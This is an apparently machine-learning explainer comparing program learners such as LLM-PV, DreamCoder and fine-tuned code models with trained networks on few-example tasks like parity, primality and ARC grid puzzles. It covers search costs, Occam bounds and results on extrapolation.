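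The result is less informative about what a network can do in a single pass, because a system that writes 14 million tokens can try an approach, notice that it fails and try another. Anthropic described such a process in more detail for a result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In a second attempt, about 60 copies of the model ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks. Ordinary programs that the network wrote and ran did much of the exact calculation. This is consistent with the finding that a ReLU network trained on x² between −1 and 1 gives a bad answer at x = 10.

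The new 3-SAT method is also a discovery about what is possible, not useful software. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Its advantage begins only beyond that size, so it had to be discovered through a proof and could not have been found by timing the algorithm on examples.

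Failures are common too. Earlier in October, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method. However, *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

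## What happens when a program learner and a trained network get the same 200 examples?

Most experiments test program learners and networks on different data, which makes the results hard to compare. *LLM-ERM* (Singhal, Malach and colleagues, 2025) gave both the same 200 labelled examples. A later, expanded version, *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, renamed the method LLM-PV, for "propose and verify".

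LLM-PV uses a language model, here OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025), to propose candidate programs. GPT-5 receives 100 of the 200 examples and makes up to five separate attempts to write a short Python function that reproduces their labels. LLM-PV discards duplicates and programs that crash, runs the rest on the other 100 examples, and returns the one with the fewest errors. LLM-PV doesn't give GPT-5 these scores, so GPT-5 can't use them to adjust its proposals.

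Because GPT-5 hasn't seen the second 100 examples, they are a fair test. A program that is wrong on more than 4.5% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of getting all 100 right. With five candidates, the chance that any such program slips through is below 5%. Singhal and colleagues also prove a guarantee for cases where even the best candidate makes some errors. If at least one of k candidates is likely to have an error of ε or less, the returned program's error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

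ε + 2√(ln(4k/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of examples in the second half. For k = 5, m = 100 and δ = 0.05 the added term is 0.35, so this version is much weaker.

Testing can't make up for a lack of good candidates, however. If each attempt has an even chance of producing the right program, five attempts will include it 97% of the time. If the chance is one in ten, that falls to 41%, and if it is one in a million, the method almost always fails.

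### Thirteen tasks at length 100

Every task is to label inputs yes or no, and each label applies to half of the examples, so guessing scores 50%. The inputs are mostly strings of 100 bits, or 100 digits for the tasks about prime numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new inputs (10,000 for LLM-PV and the trained networks).

| Question | Networks trained from scratch | Fine-tuned networks | Evolved formulas | LLM-PV |
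|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 52.2 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 100 |
| Is it odd in the first half? | 50.6 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 100 |
| Is it odd in three fixed positions? | 54.3 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 100 |
| Is it odd in ten fixed positions? | 51.3 | 50.7 | 54.0 | 100 |
| Is it odd after one step of a cellular automaton? | 50.2 | 50.8 | 48.6 | 100 |
| Does the string contain a certain pattern? | 51.5 | 61.5 | 51.1 | 100 |
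| Does it contain another pattern? | 55.1 | 59.4 | 49.7 | 100 |
| Is it a palindrome? | 51.6 | 49.7 | 87.1 | 100 |
| Are its brackets balanced? | 51.5 | 52.7 | 51.9 | 100 |
| Is the number prime? | 58.8 | 58.9 | 51.7 | 100 |
| A question about cycles in a graph | 54.7 | 65.7 | 49.3 | 96.9 |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 56.0 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 80.6 |
| Does its SHA-256 hash have an odd number of 1s? | 51.0 | 51.2 | 49.0 | 50.1 |

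The networks are three language models with between one and two billion weights, and the table shows the best of the three for each task. Those "trained from scratch" began with random weights. The fine-tuned ones had already trained on text and code, and then trained further on the 200 examples. The evolved formulas come from a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of logical formulas and repeatedly mutates and recombines the most accurate ones. (A cellular automaton updates each bit according to its own value and those of its neighbours.)

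Several other methods did no better overall. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, scored 83.6% on palindromes and 61.8% on primes but was close to chance on parity. Singhal and colleagues also put all 200 examples into the prompts of open-weight models with 30 to 33 billion weights and asked for the label of a new input. Those models scored between 41% and 61%, but on only 100 test inputs each, so differences of five points are mostly noise.

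The networks did badly even though Singhal and colleagues chose the training settings for the fine-tuned models that gave the best test scores, which would normally inflate the results. In the primes task, all the non-primes ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the last digit didn't help to identify them, but about a third were divisible by three. A rule that adds up the digits and rejects multiples of three would score about 67%, higher than any of the networks.

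More data didn't help much. Singhal and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 75 million weights, on 100,000 examples of three tasks at length 100. It fitted its training data almost perfectly but scored 50.7% on ten-position parity, 50.4% on the cellular automaton and 59.9% on primes. At length 20 the same kind of network reached 99.9% on the cellular automaton, so gradient training can learn that rule from 100,000 examples when the strings are short. It scored 53.9% on ten-position parity at length 20, but memorisation alone may explain that. The 100,000 random examples cover 9% of the roughly one million 20-bit strings, so a learner that memorised those and guessed the rest would score about 54.5%.

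LLM-PV's results also varied more than you would expect from its ten perfect scores. When Singhal and colleagues trained and tested it on balanced brackets, it scored 77.4% at length 20, 90.5% at length 40, 80.0% at length 60, 90.5% at length 80 and 100% at length 100. Longer strings shouldn't make this rule easier to find, so the perfect score was probably partly due to luck in the five attempts.

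### A separate test on longer inputs

All of these scores come from new inputs of the same length and from the same source as the training inputs. They show how much a learner can conclude from 200 examples, but not whether it can extrapolate to longer inputs. To test extrapolation, Singhal and colleagues trained on 200 examples of length 10 and tested at lengths up to 100. The networks often did well at length 10, but their accuracy fell towards 50% as the strings got longer. LLM-PV's accuracy stayed high, with perfect scores on pattern matching and three-position parity.

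Code has an advantage in the parity task. The rule depends on the same three positions at every length, so the 90 extra bits are irrelevant. A program that reads only those three positions is unaffected by the rest, but a network has weights that will respond in some way to positions that were absent from its training data.

Pattern matching is more complicated. Only 11 ten-bit strings contain the pattern 10101010, for example, so a balanced training set of 200 repeats each of them about nine times, and a network can do well at length 10 by memorising them. In all 11, the pattern starts at the first, second or third bit, so a program that checks only those positions fits every ten-bit example, including the held-back ones, as well as one that searches the whole string. GPT-5 evidently wrote the general version because people normally write pattern searches that way. The extrapolation came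 from its prior, as in the list-reversing task.

When the prior doesn't favor one of the programs that fit the examples, the learner can pick one that fails at other lengths. Singhal and colleagues mark which of LLM-PV's perfect programs are also right at every other length. For full parity and primes, LLM-PV found such a program at each of the five training lengths. For parity of the first half of the string it found none, though every program was perfect at its own training length. This is probably because `sum(x[:50]) % 2` and `sum(x[:len(x)//2]) % 2` give identical answers when every example has 100 bits. The first always adds up the first 50 bits, while the second adjusts to the length of the string. On the cellular automaton, the programs from lengths 30, 50 and 100 worked at every length, but those from lengths 20 and 25 did not.

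Galanti (2026) writes in *Revisiting ERM in the LLM Era* that length generalisation "follows naturally from representing the hypothesis as code", but the first-half parity programs are also code.

### Why parity is hard for gradient training

Gradient training works in small steps, so it depends on nearly right rules scoring better than wrong ones. In parity problems, nearly right rules score no better. Suppose the true rule checks ten positions and a learner has found nine of them. Its answer is right when the tenth bit is 0 and wrong when it is 1, so it is right half the time, the same as guessing.

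To state this more generally, let S be the set of positions that count, and write the label as +1 for an even number of 1s and −1 for an odd number:

f_S(x) = (−1)^(sum of xᵢ for i in S).

For two different sets S and T, the product f_S(x)·f_T(x) is the parity of the bits at positions that belong to exactly one of the sets. Over all strings, this parity is +1 and −1 equally often, so its average is zero and the two rules are uncorrelated.

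There are N = 100!/(10!·90!), or about 1.7 × 10¹³, ways to choose ten positions from 100, and each choice gives a different rule. For any one quantity that a learner measures, the squares of its correlations with all N rules add up to at most 1, so its typical correlation with the true rule is at most about 1/√N, or 0.00000024. An average over a few hundred examples fluctuates by a few hundredths, so a correlation this small can't be detected.

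Learning theorists study this situation with the statistical query model, in which a learner never sees individual examples and receives only approximate averages over the data. Gradient training resembles such a learner, since each step uses an average over a small batch of examples. Singhal and colleagues use the resemblance to prove a lower bound for a simplified form of it. To learn every parity rule on k of n positions, the number of examples must be at least proportional to

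√N / 2^b,

where N is now the number of ways to choose k positions from n, and b is the number of bits used to record each example's contribution to the gradient.

| Positions that count, out of 100 | Possible rules | Bits needed to single one out | √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | 161,700 | 17 | 402 |
| ten | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 | 4.2 million |
| all | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For ten positions the contrast is striking. About 44 labels nearly identify the rule, while the bound starts from about four million.

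But the precision factor 2^b reduces the four million to about 16,000 with 8 bits and about 63 with 16 bits, the precision the fine-tuned networks used. A gradient recorded with enough bits could in principle encode a whole example, and a learner with access to whole examples isn't limited to averages, so this weakening isn't just a defect of the proof.

The theorem also assumes that training uses fresh examples at every step, changes one weight at a time, and reaches an error of 25% or less with probability at least 5/6 whichever parity rule is true. The networks in the experiment instead reused the same examples hundreds of times and adjusted many weights at once. Because the bound includes an unspecified constant, it shows how the difficulty grows with string length but doesn't predict that a particular network will fail with 100,000 examples. It also doesn't explain the failure on full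 parity, because N is 1 there. Galanti calls the difficulty "statistical and fundamental, not a matter of model capacity or hyperparameter tuning". That describes the idealised learner well, but the evidence about the networks in the experiment comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

### Solving parity with equations

A standard method from algebra learns parity rules easily, with no need to search through programs. Give each position an unknown that is 1 if the position counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then becomes an equation in which sums wrap around, so that 1 + 1 = 0. With three positions, for example, suppose the string 110 has label 1 (odd), 011 has label 1, and 010 has label 0. The equations are

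s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₂ = 0,

so s₁ and s₃ are both 1, and the rule checks the first and third positions.

For longer strings, Gaussian elimination solves the equations by adding them together to remove one unknown at a time. With 100 unknowns, this takes about a million simple operations, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. One hundred random examples give 100 equations, which have exactly one solution about 29% of the time. Otherwise they usually have two or four, but the wrong ones typically involve about 50 positions, so the ten-position rule is easy to identify.

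GPT-5 seems to have used this method. Singhal and colleagues published a summary of its reasoning on ten-position parity, in which it starts with simple guesses, moves on to linear algebra modulo 2, and finds the exact ten positions. GPT-5 then wrote the rule as a program.

The cellular automaton task has a similar underlying structure. Each bit becomes x_(i−1) XOR (x_i OR x_(i+1)), where XOR is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and the label is the parity of the result. Expanding this formula shows that the label is the parity of a sum: the number of 1s that aren't at either end of the string plus the number of pairs of adjacent 1s. In its reasoning on this task, GPT-5 again looked for a linear solution first. When that failed, it tried combinations of features that included the first and last bits and the parity of certain two-bit patterns, which are the right features to combine.

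The parity results are therefore weak evidence that programs are a better way to represent rules. Gaussian elimination returns a list of 100 zeros and ones, which could equally well be stored as the weights of a tiny network that adds up its weighted inputs and checks whether the total is odd. The two columns of scores on these tasks differ because the learners searched for the rule in different ways.

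### Two rules that LLM-PV missed

The correct program for deciding whether a number plus 47 is prime adds 47 and then runs an ordinary primality test. LLM-PV scored 80.6% on this task, so it can't have returned that program consistently. Singhal and colleagues take the score as a sign that the method often finds "a transferable computational structure", but it also shows that a tiny change to a familiar rule was enough to make the proposer fail at least some of the time.

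GPT-5 had enough examples to find the number 47. A simple loop could try every offset from 0 to 999 and check whether adding it makes all the "yes" examples prime. Only about one in 230 numbers of this size is prime, so a wrong offset would almost never pass even five of these examples, and the prompt contained about 50. At least some of the time, GPT-5 didn't carry out this search.

The other failure was SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. The task was to say whether those bits contain an odd number of 1s. LLM-PV scored 50.1%, as did most other methods, give or take a point or two. Galanti's commentary on the results presents this as confirmation that the method depends on "compressible hypotheses", but the rule is compressible. Python's standard library includes SHA-256, and with it the whole rule fits on one line:

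`bin(int(sha256(x).hexdigest(), 16)).count("1") % 2`

Even without the library, the full algorithm takes only a page or two of code. 100 labels would be ample to confirm the right guess, because an unrelated rule has only one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of matching them all. But nothing in the examples points towards SHA-256. Changing one input bit scrambles the output, so a learner can't test part of the rule or improve a wrong guess, and the labels don't give easily solved equations as they do for parity. Galanti states the condition more accurately elsewhere in the same piece: the method fails if the rule has no short "exploitable" program, or if the language model gives useful candidates almost no probability.

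A short program therefore satisfies the third premise of the argument for extrapolation, that the true rule is short in the chosen language, but it doesn't make the learner any more likely to find that rule, which is the fourth premise.

### What gave LLM-PV its advantage

The genetic algorithm is an important comparison because it is also a program learner. Its formulas combine input bits with AND, OR, NOT and XOR, so they can express every parity rule exactly. Yet it stayed near chance on parity after evolving 300 or 500 formulas for 80 generations, up to 40,000 candidates in all. Much like gradient training, evolution needs partial credit, but on parity a formula with nine of the ten positions right survives no more often than a random one.

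LLM-PV differed from it mainly in the proposer, GPT-5, which already knew a great deal relevant to the tasks. According to Singhal and colleagues' summary of its reasoning on primes, GPT-5 began with rules about digits, moved on to divisibility by small primes, and ended with the Miller–Rabin test. This well-known algorithm runs random arithmetic checks on a number, each of which detects a non-prime at least three-quarters of the time. Nobody could derive it from 100 labelled numbers. GPT-5 knew it from pretraining and needed the labels only to identify which familiar rule applied. Twenty labels would almost always be enough to pick one rule from a thousand familiar yes-or-no rules. The 200 examples were therefore the data GPT-5 needed in addition to its pretraining, while the networks trained from scratch had nothing else to learn from.

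GPT-5 could also run code while it worked, and it did far worse when it couldn't. Singhal and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from "programmatic search", in which the model writes code, runs it, inspects the failures and refines its ideas. The limit of five candidates therefore applies only to the programs it submitted, not to the code it tried along the way. Open-weight models that proposed programs without tools found a rule only occasionally. Their better results included 83.5% on one of the patterns and 80.4% on balanced brackets, but most of their scores were near 50%.

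Better evidence that returning programs helps comes from tests that kept the tools but changed what the system had to return. When a model with tools had to return labels instead of a program, it did clearly worse than LLM-PV. Singhal and colleagues also tested two general-purpose machine learning agents, MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML, which both used GPT-5 with tools and returned trained predictors. AIDE-ML scored between roughly 49% and 55.5% on every task, and MLAgentBench also failed on most of them. GPT-5's knowledge and tools were evidently not enough when the system used them to find a predictor to train.

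Even in this comparison, the prompts differed as well as the outputs. Singhal and colleagues tested five wordings of the LLM-PV prompt, all of which request a concise Python function that uses explicit logic or mathematics instead of trained weights. This gives GPT-5 a clue that a short exact rule probably exists, which is valuable when the data look random. The prompt for predicting labels directly requests only a hypothesis that "approximates the underlying relationship". One could separate the effect of the clue from the effect of writing a program by telling the machine-learning agents that the labels follow a short exact rule and letting them return either code or weights.

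## How is the program found, and what does finding it cost?

A learner without a proposer like GPT-5 has to search the candidate programs itself. The simplest method is to try every string of one symbol, then every string of two, and so on, until a program fits the examples. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* counts 128¹⁰ strings of length ten, or about 1.2 × 10²¹, for an alphabet of 128 characters. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 37,000 years, and ten characters is very little code, since even the expression `(+ x 1)` takes seven.

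The number of examples needed grows much more slowly than the number of candidate programs. By the Occam bound, each extra character in the true program adds about 100 to the number of examples that guarantee at most 5% error, but multiplies the number of candidates by 128.

Most random strings aren't valid programs, so practical searches combine whole building blocks and skip combinations that make no sense, such as adding one to a list. Even these searches are far too slow for many tasks. Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder with several alternatives, including a search of this kind that ran for 24 hours per task and tested up to 400 million programs for each. On drawing and tower-building tasks, none of the alternatives solved more than 60%, while DreamCoder solved nearly all.

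### Which candidate to try next

Searching strictly by length has another problem, which is that a short program may run forever. Levin search, which dates from 1973, deals with this by dividing up the computing time. Each program gets a share equal to its prior probability, which is 2^(−k) for a program of k bits. If the right program has k bits and needs t steps to reproduce the examples, it finishes by the time the whole search has used about

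t · 2^k steps.

The add-one-and-reverse program is 24 bits long. If it runs for 100 steps, the search takes about 1.7 billion steps, which a computer can do in a few seconds. At a billion steps per second, finding a 60-bit program with the same running time would take more than 3,000 years.

The probabilities can also come from a better guide than program length. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) adapts Levin's idea to tree search. For programs, each node would be an unfinished program, and each step down the tree would add a symbol. If the search always tried the most probable node first, an endless branch of nodes with probability 1/2 would keep it from ever reaching a solution with probability 1/4. Levin tree search instead orders nodes by depth divided by probability. It reaches a solution with depth d and probability π after expanding at most d/π nodes.

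With 16 equally likely symbols, this limit is about 100 million nodes for the six-symbol list program. If a guide gave each correct symbol a probability of one half, the limit would be 6 × 2⁶ = 384 nodes. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves a lower bound that also grows with d/π, so a poor guide makes the search long. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses a language model as the guide.

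A search can also save work by running parts of a program before the whole is complete. Bottom-up search builds small expressions first and combines them into larger ones. It runs each new expression on the example inputs and discards it if an earlier one gave the same outputs. For instance, `(+ x 1)` and `(+ 1 x)` always give the same output, so the search keeps only one and builds nothing from the other.

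In the list task, this method also discards `(if (> (length x) 3) nil x)` as a duplicate of `x`, because no example has more than three numbers. When two expressions give the same output on every example, the search saves time by keeping the simpler one and never considering the other again, but this makes its preference for short programs irreversible.

Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report in *HYSYNTH* (2024) that a bottom-up search with this kind of pruning had to go through about 450,000 programs to solve one puzzle about coloured grids. The search took four and a half minutes.

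Some languages make most of the search unnecessary. Li and Ellis (2024) explain in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* that FlashFill is fast because its designers chose functions that the system can, roughly, run backwards. It works back from the desired output in polynomial time. But few languages have this property, and FlashFill's language covers little beyond common spreadsheet edits.

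### How DreamCoder builds its own language

DreamCoder makes the search easier by learning a language in which the solutions are shorter. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly

breadth^depth,

where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of functions that look plausible at each choice. DreamCoder reduces both by repeating a cycle of three phases.

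In the first phase, waking, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve its training tasks. A neural network takes a task's examples as input and estimates how likely the solution is to use each function. DreamCoder uses these estimates to try the most probable programs first, and it keeps up to five solutions for each task.

The second phase, abstraction, adds routines to the library. Suppose DreamCoder has used only basic operations to write two programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from every number. Both programs go through the list in the same way and differ only in what they do to each number. DreamCoder rewrites them in many equivalent forms, looking for a part they can share, and so rediscovers `map`. Each program has about 10¹⁴ equivalent forms, which would take centuries to list one by one, but DreamCoder stores them all in a structure with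 about a million nodes. It then adds the routine that most reduces the combined length of the library and all the solutions written with it.

The third phase, dreaming, trains the network. Half of the training material comes from tasks that DreamCoder has already solved. For the other half, it writes random programs with its current library and runs them to create new tasks. It can create an unlimited number of these, which helps because there are usually only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train a large network.

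Six of these cycles shortened the sorting program from 32 function calls to five, and the search for it from more than 10⁷² years to under ten minutes.

Putting made-up numbers into the formula shows why. With ten plausible functions at each choice, there are 10³² programs with 32 calls. Extending the library to 30 functions increases the breadth, but if it shortens the program to five calls, there are only about 24 million possibilities. If the network then narrows each choice to five functions, about 3,000 remain.

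The 109 training tasks behind that library had 15 examples each, or 1,635 in total. Ellis and colleagues call five to ten examples per task typical. Training took about a day on 20 to 100 processors in most domains, but it made later searches much faster. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before training and 79.6% afterwards.

The list tasks also started with `map` and `fold` already in the language. In another experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder only recursion and basic operations from 1959 Lisp, along with 20 introductory programming exercises. It solved all 20 and reinvented `map` and `fold`, but this took about five days on 64 processors, or more than 7,000 processor-hours. That gives some idea of how much computation a designer saves by including those two routines.

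### Language models as proposers

A language model trained on code can propose whole programs. If each attempt produces a good program with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to find one, and about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of success. Picking ten-character strings at random makes p about 10^(−21) for any one program, which is no better than trying every string. A language model reduces the number of attempts to the extent that it gives good programs a higher probability.

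A better prior reduces the search far more than it reduces the number of examples needed, because the Occam bound depends on a program's prior probability only through its logarithm. Raising that probability from 2^(−60) to one in a million reduces the examples needed by about 60%. If a proposer samples programs from the same prior, the average number of attempts needed to find the program falls from about 10¹⁸ to a million.

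Li and Ellis tested proposers of this kind by fine-tuning open-weight models of 2024, with 7 and 33 billion weights, to write programs from examples. On text editing, the larger model solved 82% of the problems, compared with 33% for FlashFill in Excel. The larger model almost never wrote a correct program on the first try and needed tens or hundreds of attempts, each checked against the examples. This took a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

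Program length was a poor predictor of how many attempts a problem would take. The best predictor was the probability that the model assigned to the program after processing the examples. The probability it assigned beforehand predicted less well, so the model was using the examples to generate its proposals, rather than just producing common programs until one happened to fit.

A language model can help guide a search even when all its proposals are wrong. Barke and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten solutions to the grid puzzle. None was correct, but nearly all used the right building blocks. Their system counts how often each building block appears in the proposals and has the bottom-up search try the common ones earlier. For this puzzle, that reduced the search from 450,000 programs to 220,000 and the time to about a minute. Across 299 tasks in three domains, the system solved 58%, search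 without guidance solved 40%, and the language model alone solved 6%.

A search that takes little compute can also find the wrong kind of program. *ReaComp* (2026) describes using a language model's reasoning to build a conventional search program. In one case study, the rules the system found were about 70–80% accurate when they could be any length, but only about 30% accurate when they had to be compact. *ReaComp* suggests that checking candidates only against the examples favours rules that fit them over rules that capture the general pattern.

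### Unfamiliar programs

Proposers are less effective on tasks unlike those they trained on. Li and Ellis's smaller model solved 76% of text-editing test problems when its training data was built from the same collection as the test, but 59% when the data was built from an easier collection. They then had the model attempt problems of the new kind and added its successful programs to the training data. This raised scores by about ten percentage points or more in each domain and roughly tripled the number of long drawing programs the model could find. It didn't help with problems very different from those the model could already solve occasionally.

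Examples can also make more recent models perform worse. *FindStatBench* (2026) tested eleven models on writing programs about mathematical objects such as trees and partitions, given a description and a few examples. For some classical constructions, the description alone was enough for a perfect program, but adding five worked examples reduced the score to nearly zero. The models apparently tried to work out a rule from the examples instead of writing the standard version. The strongest models scored within about one percentage point of each other, and a mid-tier model that made five attempts did as well as all eleven combined.

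Few people outside the companies that train large models know exactly what was in the training data, so it is usually hard to know how unfamiliar a test is. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch. Their programs are formulas with one variable, the four arithmetic operations and five functions, including sine and square root. The researchers generated all the valid formulas with up to six operations, about seven million, and used a million for training. For each test, the transformer received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write the formula.

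They measured how far apart formulas are in two ways, by the structure of the code and by the shape of the graph. For each measure, they trained networks on formulas from the central 80% of the space, then tested them on new formulas from the same region and from the outer 20%.

| What is unfamiliar in the outer region | Attempts | Solved in the central region | Solved in the outer region |
|---|---|---|---|
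| Shape of the graph | 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Shape of the graph | 10 | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Structure of the code | 1 | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Structure of the code | 10 | 41.6% | 30.5% |

Unfamiliar graphs caused no difficulty, but unfamiliar code structure reduced the success rate by almost a third. Larger networks did better everywhere, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures remained. Each further gain of the same size also required several times as much computing power.

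In these failures, the examples were enough to identify the function, but the network couldn't find a formula for it. Singling out one of seven million formulas takes about 23 bits, and 1,000 pairs of numbers contain far more than that.

The scores for ten attempts also show that an average success rate can be misleading. If every formula in the central region had an 18.8% chance on each attempt, ten attempts would solve about 88% of them. The actual figure was 41.6%, which suggests that the chance was very low for many formulas. For those, the expected number of attempts needed (1/p) is so large that making more attempts helps little.

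Voigt and colleagues argue that large language models do well on coding benchmarks largely because their pretraining data contain something close to almost any problem. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, since their networks had at most eight layers, wrote no intermediate steps and couldn't run or correct their programs. The AI-written algorithm for 3-SAT is evidence that systems that can write intermediate steps and run and correct their programs can find solutions much less like known ones.

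### When every candidate needs new data

A learner with ten labelled examples can test a million programs on them, which takes computing time but no new data. When the program controls an agent, such as a robot, different programs take different actions and lead to different situations, so the learner has to run the agent with each program to find out how well it does. Each test then requires new data as well as computing time.

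Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* that the best existing methods needed tens of millions of program runs. They worked mainly with Karel, a small language for controlling a robot on a grid. Each method could try up to a million programs, and each program was run on 32 variants of the task, making up to 32 million runs.

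In one task, DoorKey, the robot must pick up a marker, which opens a door to a second room, and then place the marker on a goal there. Earlier methods tried up to a million programs without solving it, and most stalled at about half the maximum reward. Liu and colleagues' method starts with programs that GPT-4 writes from a description of the task, then makes random changes and keeps those that increase the reward. The method solved DoorKey within about 500,000 programs. GPT-4's programs already divided the task into two stages, and the search mainly had to improve how the robot moved around. GPT-4 couldn't solve the task alone because its revisions stopped helping after about two rounds.

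The language model therefore at least halved the number of programs needed, but running 500,000 programs 32 times each still takes 16 million runs. A simulator can handle that many, but a physical robot would need about 30 years at one minute per run.

### Searching by gradient

Random changes to a program are wasteful because they aren't guided towards improvement. Gradients provide that guidance, but only for quantities that can change smoothly, and ordinary code can't be 30% `map` and 70% `fold`. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets round this by learning its own programming language.

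One neural network takes the examples as input and writes a program, a sequence of symbols from a learned vocabulary. A second network executes the program one symbol at a time. Both learn only from inputs and outputs, without human-written programs. During training, each position in the program can hold a blend of several symbols, so gradients can be computed. The system gradually pushes each blend towards a single symbol. On a new task, it makes a first guess and then adjusts the blends by gradient steps, from several starting points, until the program reproduces the examples.

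In one experiment, the training tasks required moving the items of a list one to five places to the left, and the test tasks required moving them six to ten. The system learned one symbol for a move of one place and another for a move of two. To move the items eight places, it used the first symbol four times and the second twice. The table shows the accuracy on this and two similar tests.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | Best other neural method | First guess | After gradient search |
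|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1–5 places | Move 6–10 places | 3% | 0% | 99% |
| Move 7–9 places | Move 1–3 places | about 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Single operations | Two operations combined | 29% | 17% | 91% |

The first test requires longer programs than those in training, but all the lists have 20 items, so it doesn't measure generalisation to longer lists. The results depend on the program-like parts of the design. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed the step-by-step execution, or made the programs or the intermediate results continuous, accuracy fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

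They also trained the system on 11.6 million tasks from DeepCoder, a benchmark of list programs, where it was competitive with a method that had access to the correct programs during training. The learned language is still very limited. It has no branches and can't express an operation such as "add k" for a variable k. Macfarlane and colleagues say the amount of computation the search needs is a main bottleneck. The method also relies on small changes making a program measurably better, so it would probably struggle with parity rules for the same reason that ordinary gradient training does.

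### Should the earlier data count?

All of these learners use information from outside the task they are solving.

| Learner | Information from outside the task |
|---|---|
| FlashFill | a language and search method that experts designed for text editing |
| DreamCoder on lists | 1,635 examples from 109 tasks, and a starting language with `map` and `fold` |
| The fine-tuned models of Li and Ellis | pretraining on code, 40 to 200 starting problems per domain, and many more problems generated from them |
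| LLM-PV | GPT-5's pretraining |
| The learned language of Macfarlane and colleagues | 11.6 million training tasks for DeepCoder |

There are good reasons to leave this information out of the count. DreamCoder's 1,635 examples, spread over a thousand new tasks, would add fewer than two per task. People also rely on earlier learning. Someone who sees the add-one-and-reverse rule in three pairs already knows how to count and what a list is, but nobody treats their schooling as extra examples. Finally, a test on fresh examples is valid whether the proposer worked out the program or remembered it.

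On the other hand, a learner that has already seen the answer only has to recognise it. Li and Ellis's model solved every problem in one well-known set of list tasks, but they acknowledge that many of those problems were plausibly in its pretraining data. The savings also shrink when a task is less familiar, as the drop from 76% to 59% shows. Users with unusual problems may need many more attempts, and they can't tell this from the number of examples reported for familiar problems.

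An experiment can avoid the dispute by giving program learners and networks the same earlier data, and the list experiments by Macfarlane and colleagues come close to this. Every method trained on 100,000 batches of 512 tasks, about 51 million tasks in all, and scored nearly perfectly on familiar tasks. Extra training data therefore can't explain the large differences on unfamiliar tasks. Those differences came from combining a program-like representation with a search, since without the search the same system never correctly shifted a list by six or more places.

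## What do few-example puzzles show about program learning?

Since learners do worse on unfamiliar tasks, a useful test needs tasks they can't have seen before. Chollet built such a test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right, usually with two attempts. The grids have up to 30 cells a side and ten colours.

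Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that no two puzzles share a rule. A designer therefore can't write the rules into a system in advance, and the two to six example pairs in each puzzle are far too few to train an ordinary network. The rules use only concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and telling same from different.

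ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but is harder. Its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most puzzles now combine two or more rules. When ARC-AGI-2 launched, every puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts, while plain language models scored 0%, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2025). ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive games instead.

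### One puzzle and its program

In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, every input is a three-by-three grid of black and gray cells, and every output is six by six. Here is one of the three example pairs, with G for gray, B for blue, R for red and a dot for black:

```
G . .         B R . . . .
. G .    →    R B . . . .
. . G         . . B R . .
              . . R B . .
              . . . . B R
              . . . . R B
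```

Each gray cell becomes a small blue-and-red checkerboard, and each black cell becomes four black cells. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, print a Python program that a network wrote for this puzzle. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
def transform(grid):
    rows, cols = grid.shape
    out = np.zeros((2*rows, 2*cols))    # all black
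    for x in range(rows):
        for y in range(cols):
            if grid[x, y] == GRAY:
                out[2*x:2*x+2, 2*y:2*y+2] = [[BLUE, RED], [RED, BLUE]]
    return out
```

The program makes a black grid with twice the input's height and width, then goes through the input cell by cell and writes a checkerboard wherever a cell is gray.

Three pairs are plenty of data for this puzzle. An output of 36 cells in ten colours carries about 120 bits, so a program that filled the cells at random would match a single example about once in 10³⁶ attempts. The wrong programs most likely to fit the examples are again the ones that resemble the right one. Li and colleagues give another program for the same puzzle that always loops over three rows and three columns and returns a six-by-six grid. It fits all three examples and also gets the test grid right, because that grid is three by three too.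 It would fail on a four-by-four grid, much like the parity program that always added up the first 50 bits. This puzzle therefore tests learning from a few examples but not extrapolation to larger inputs.

### Writing the program or giving the answer

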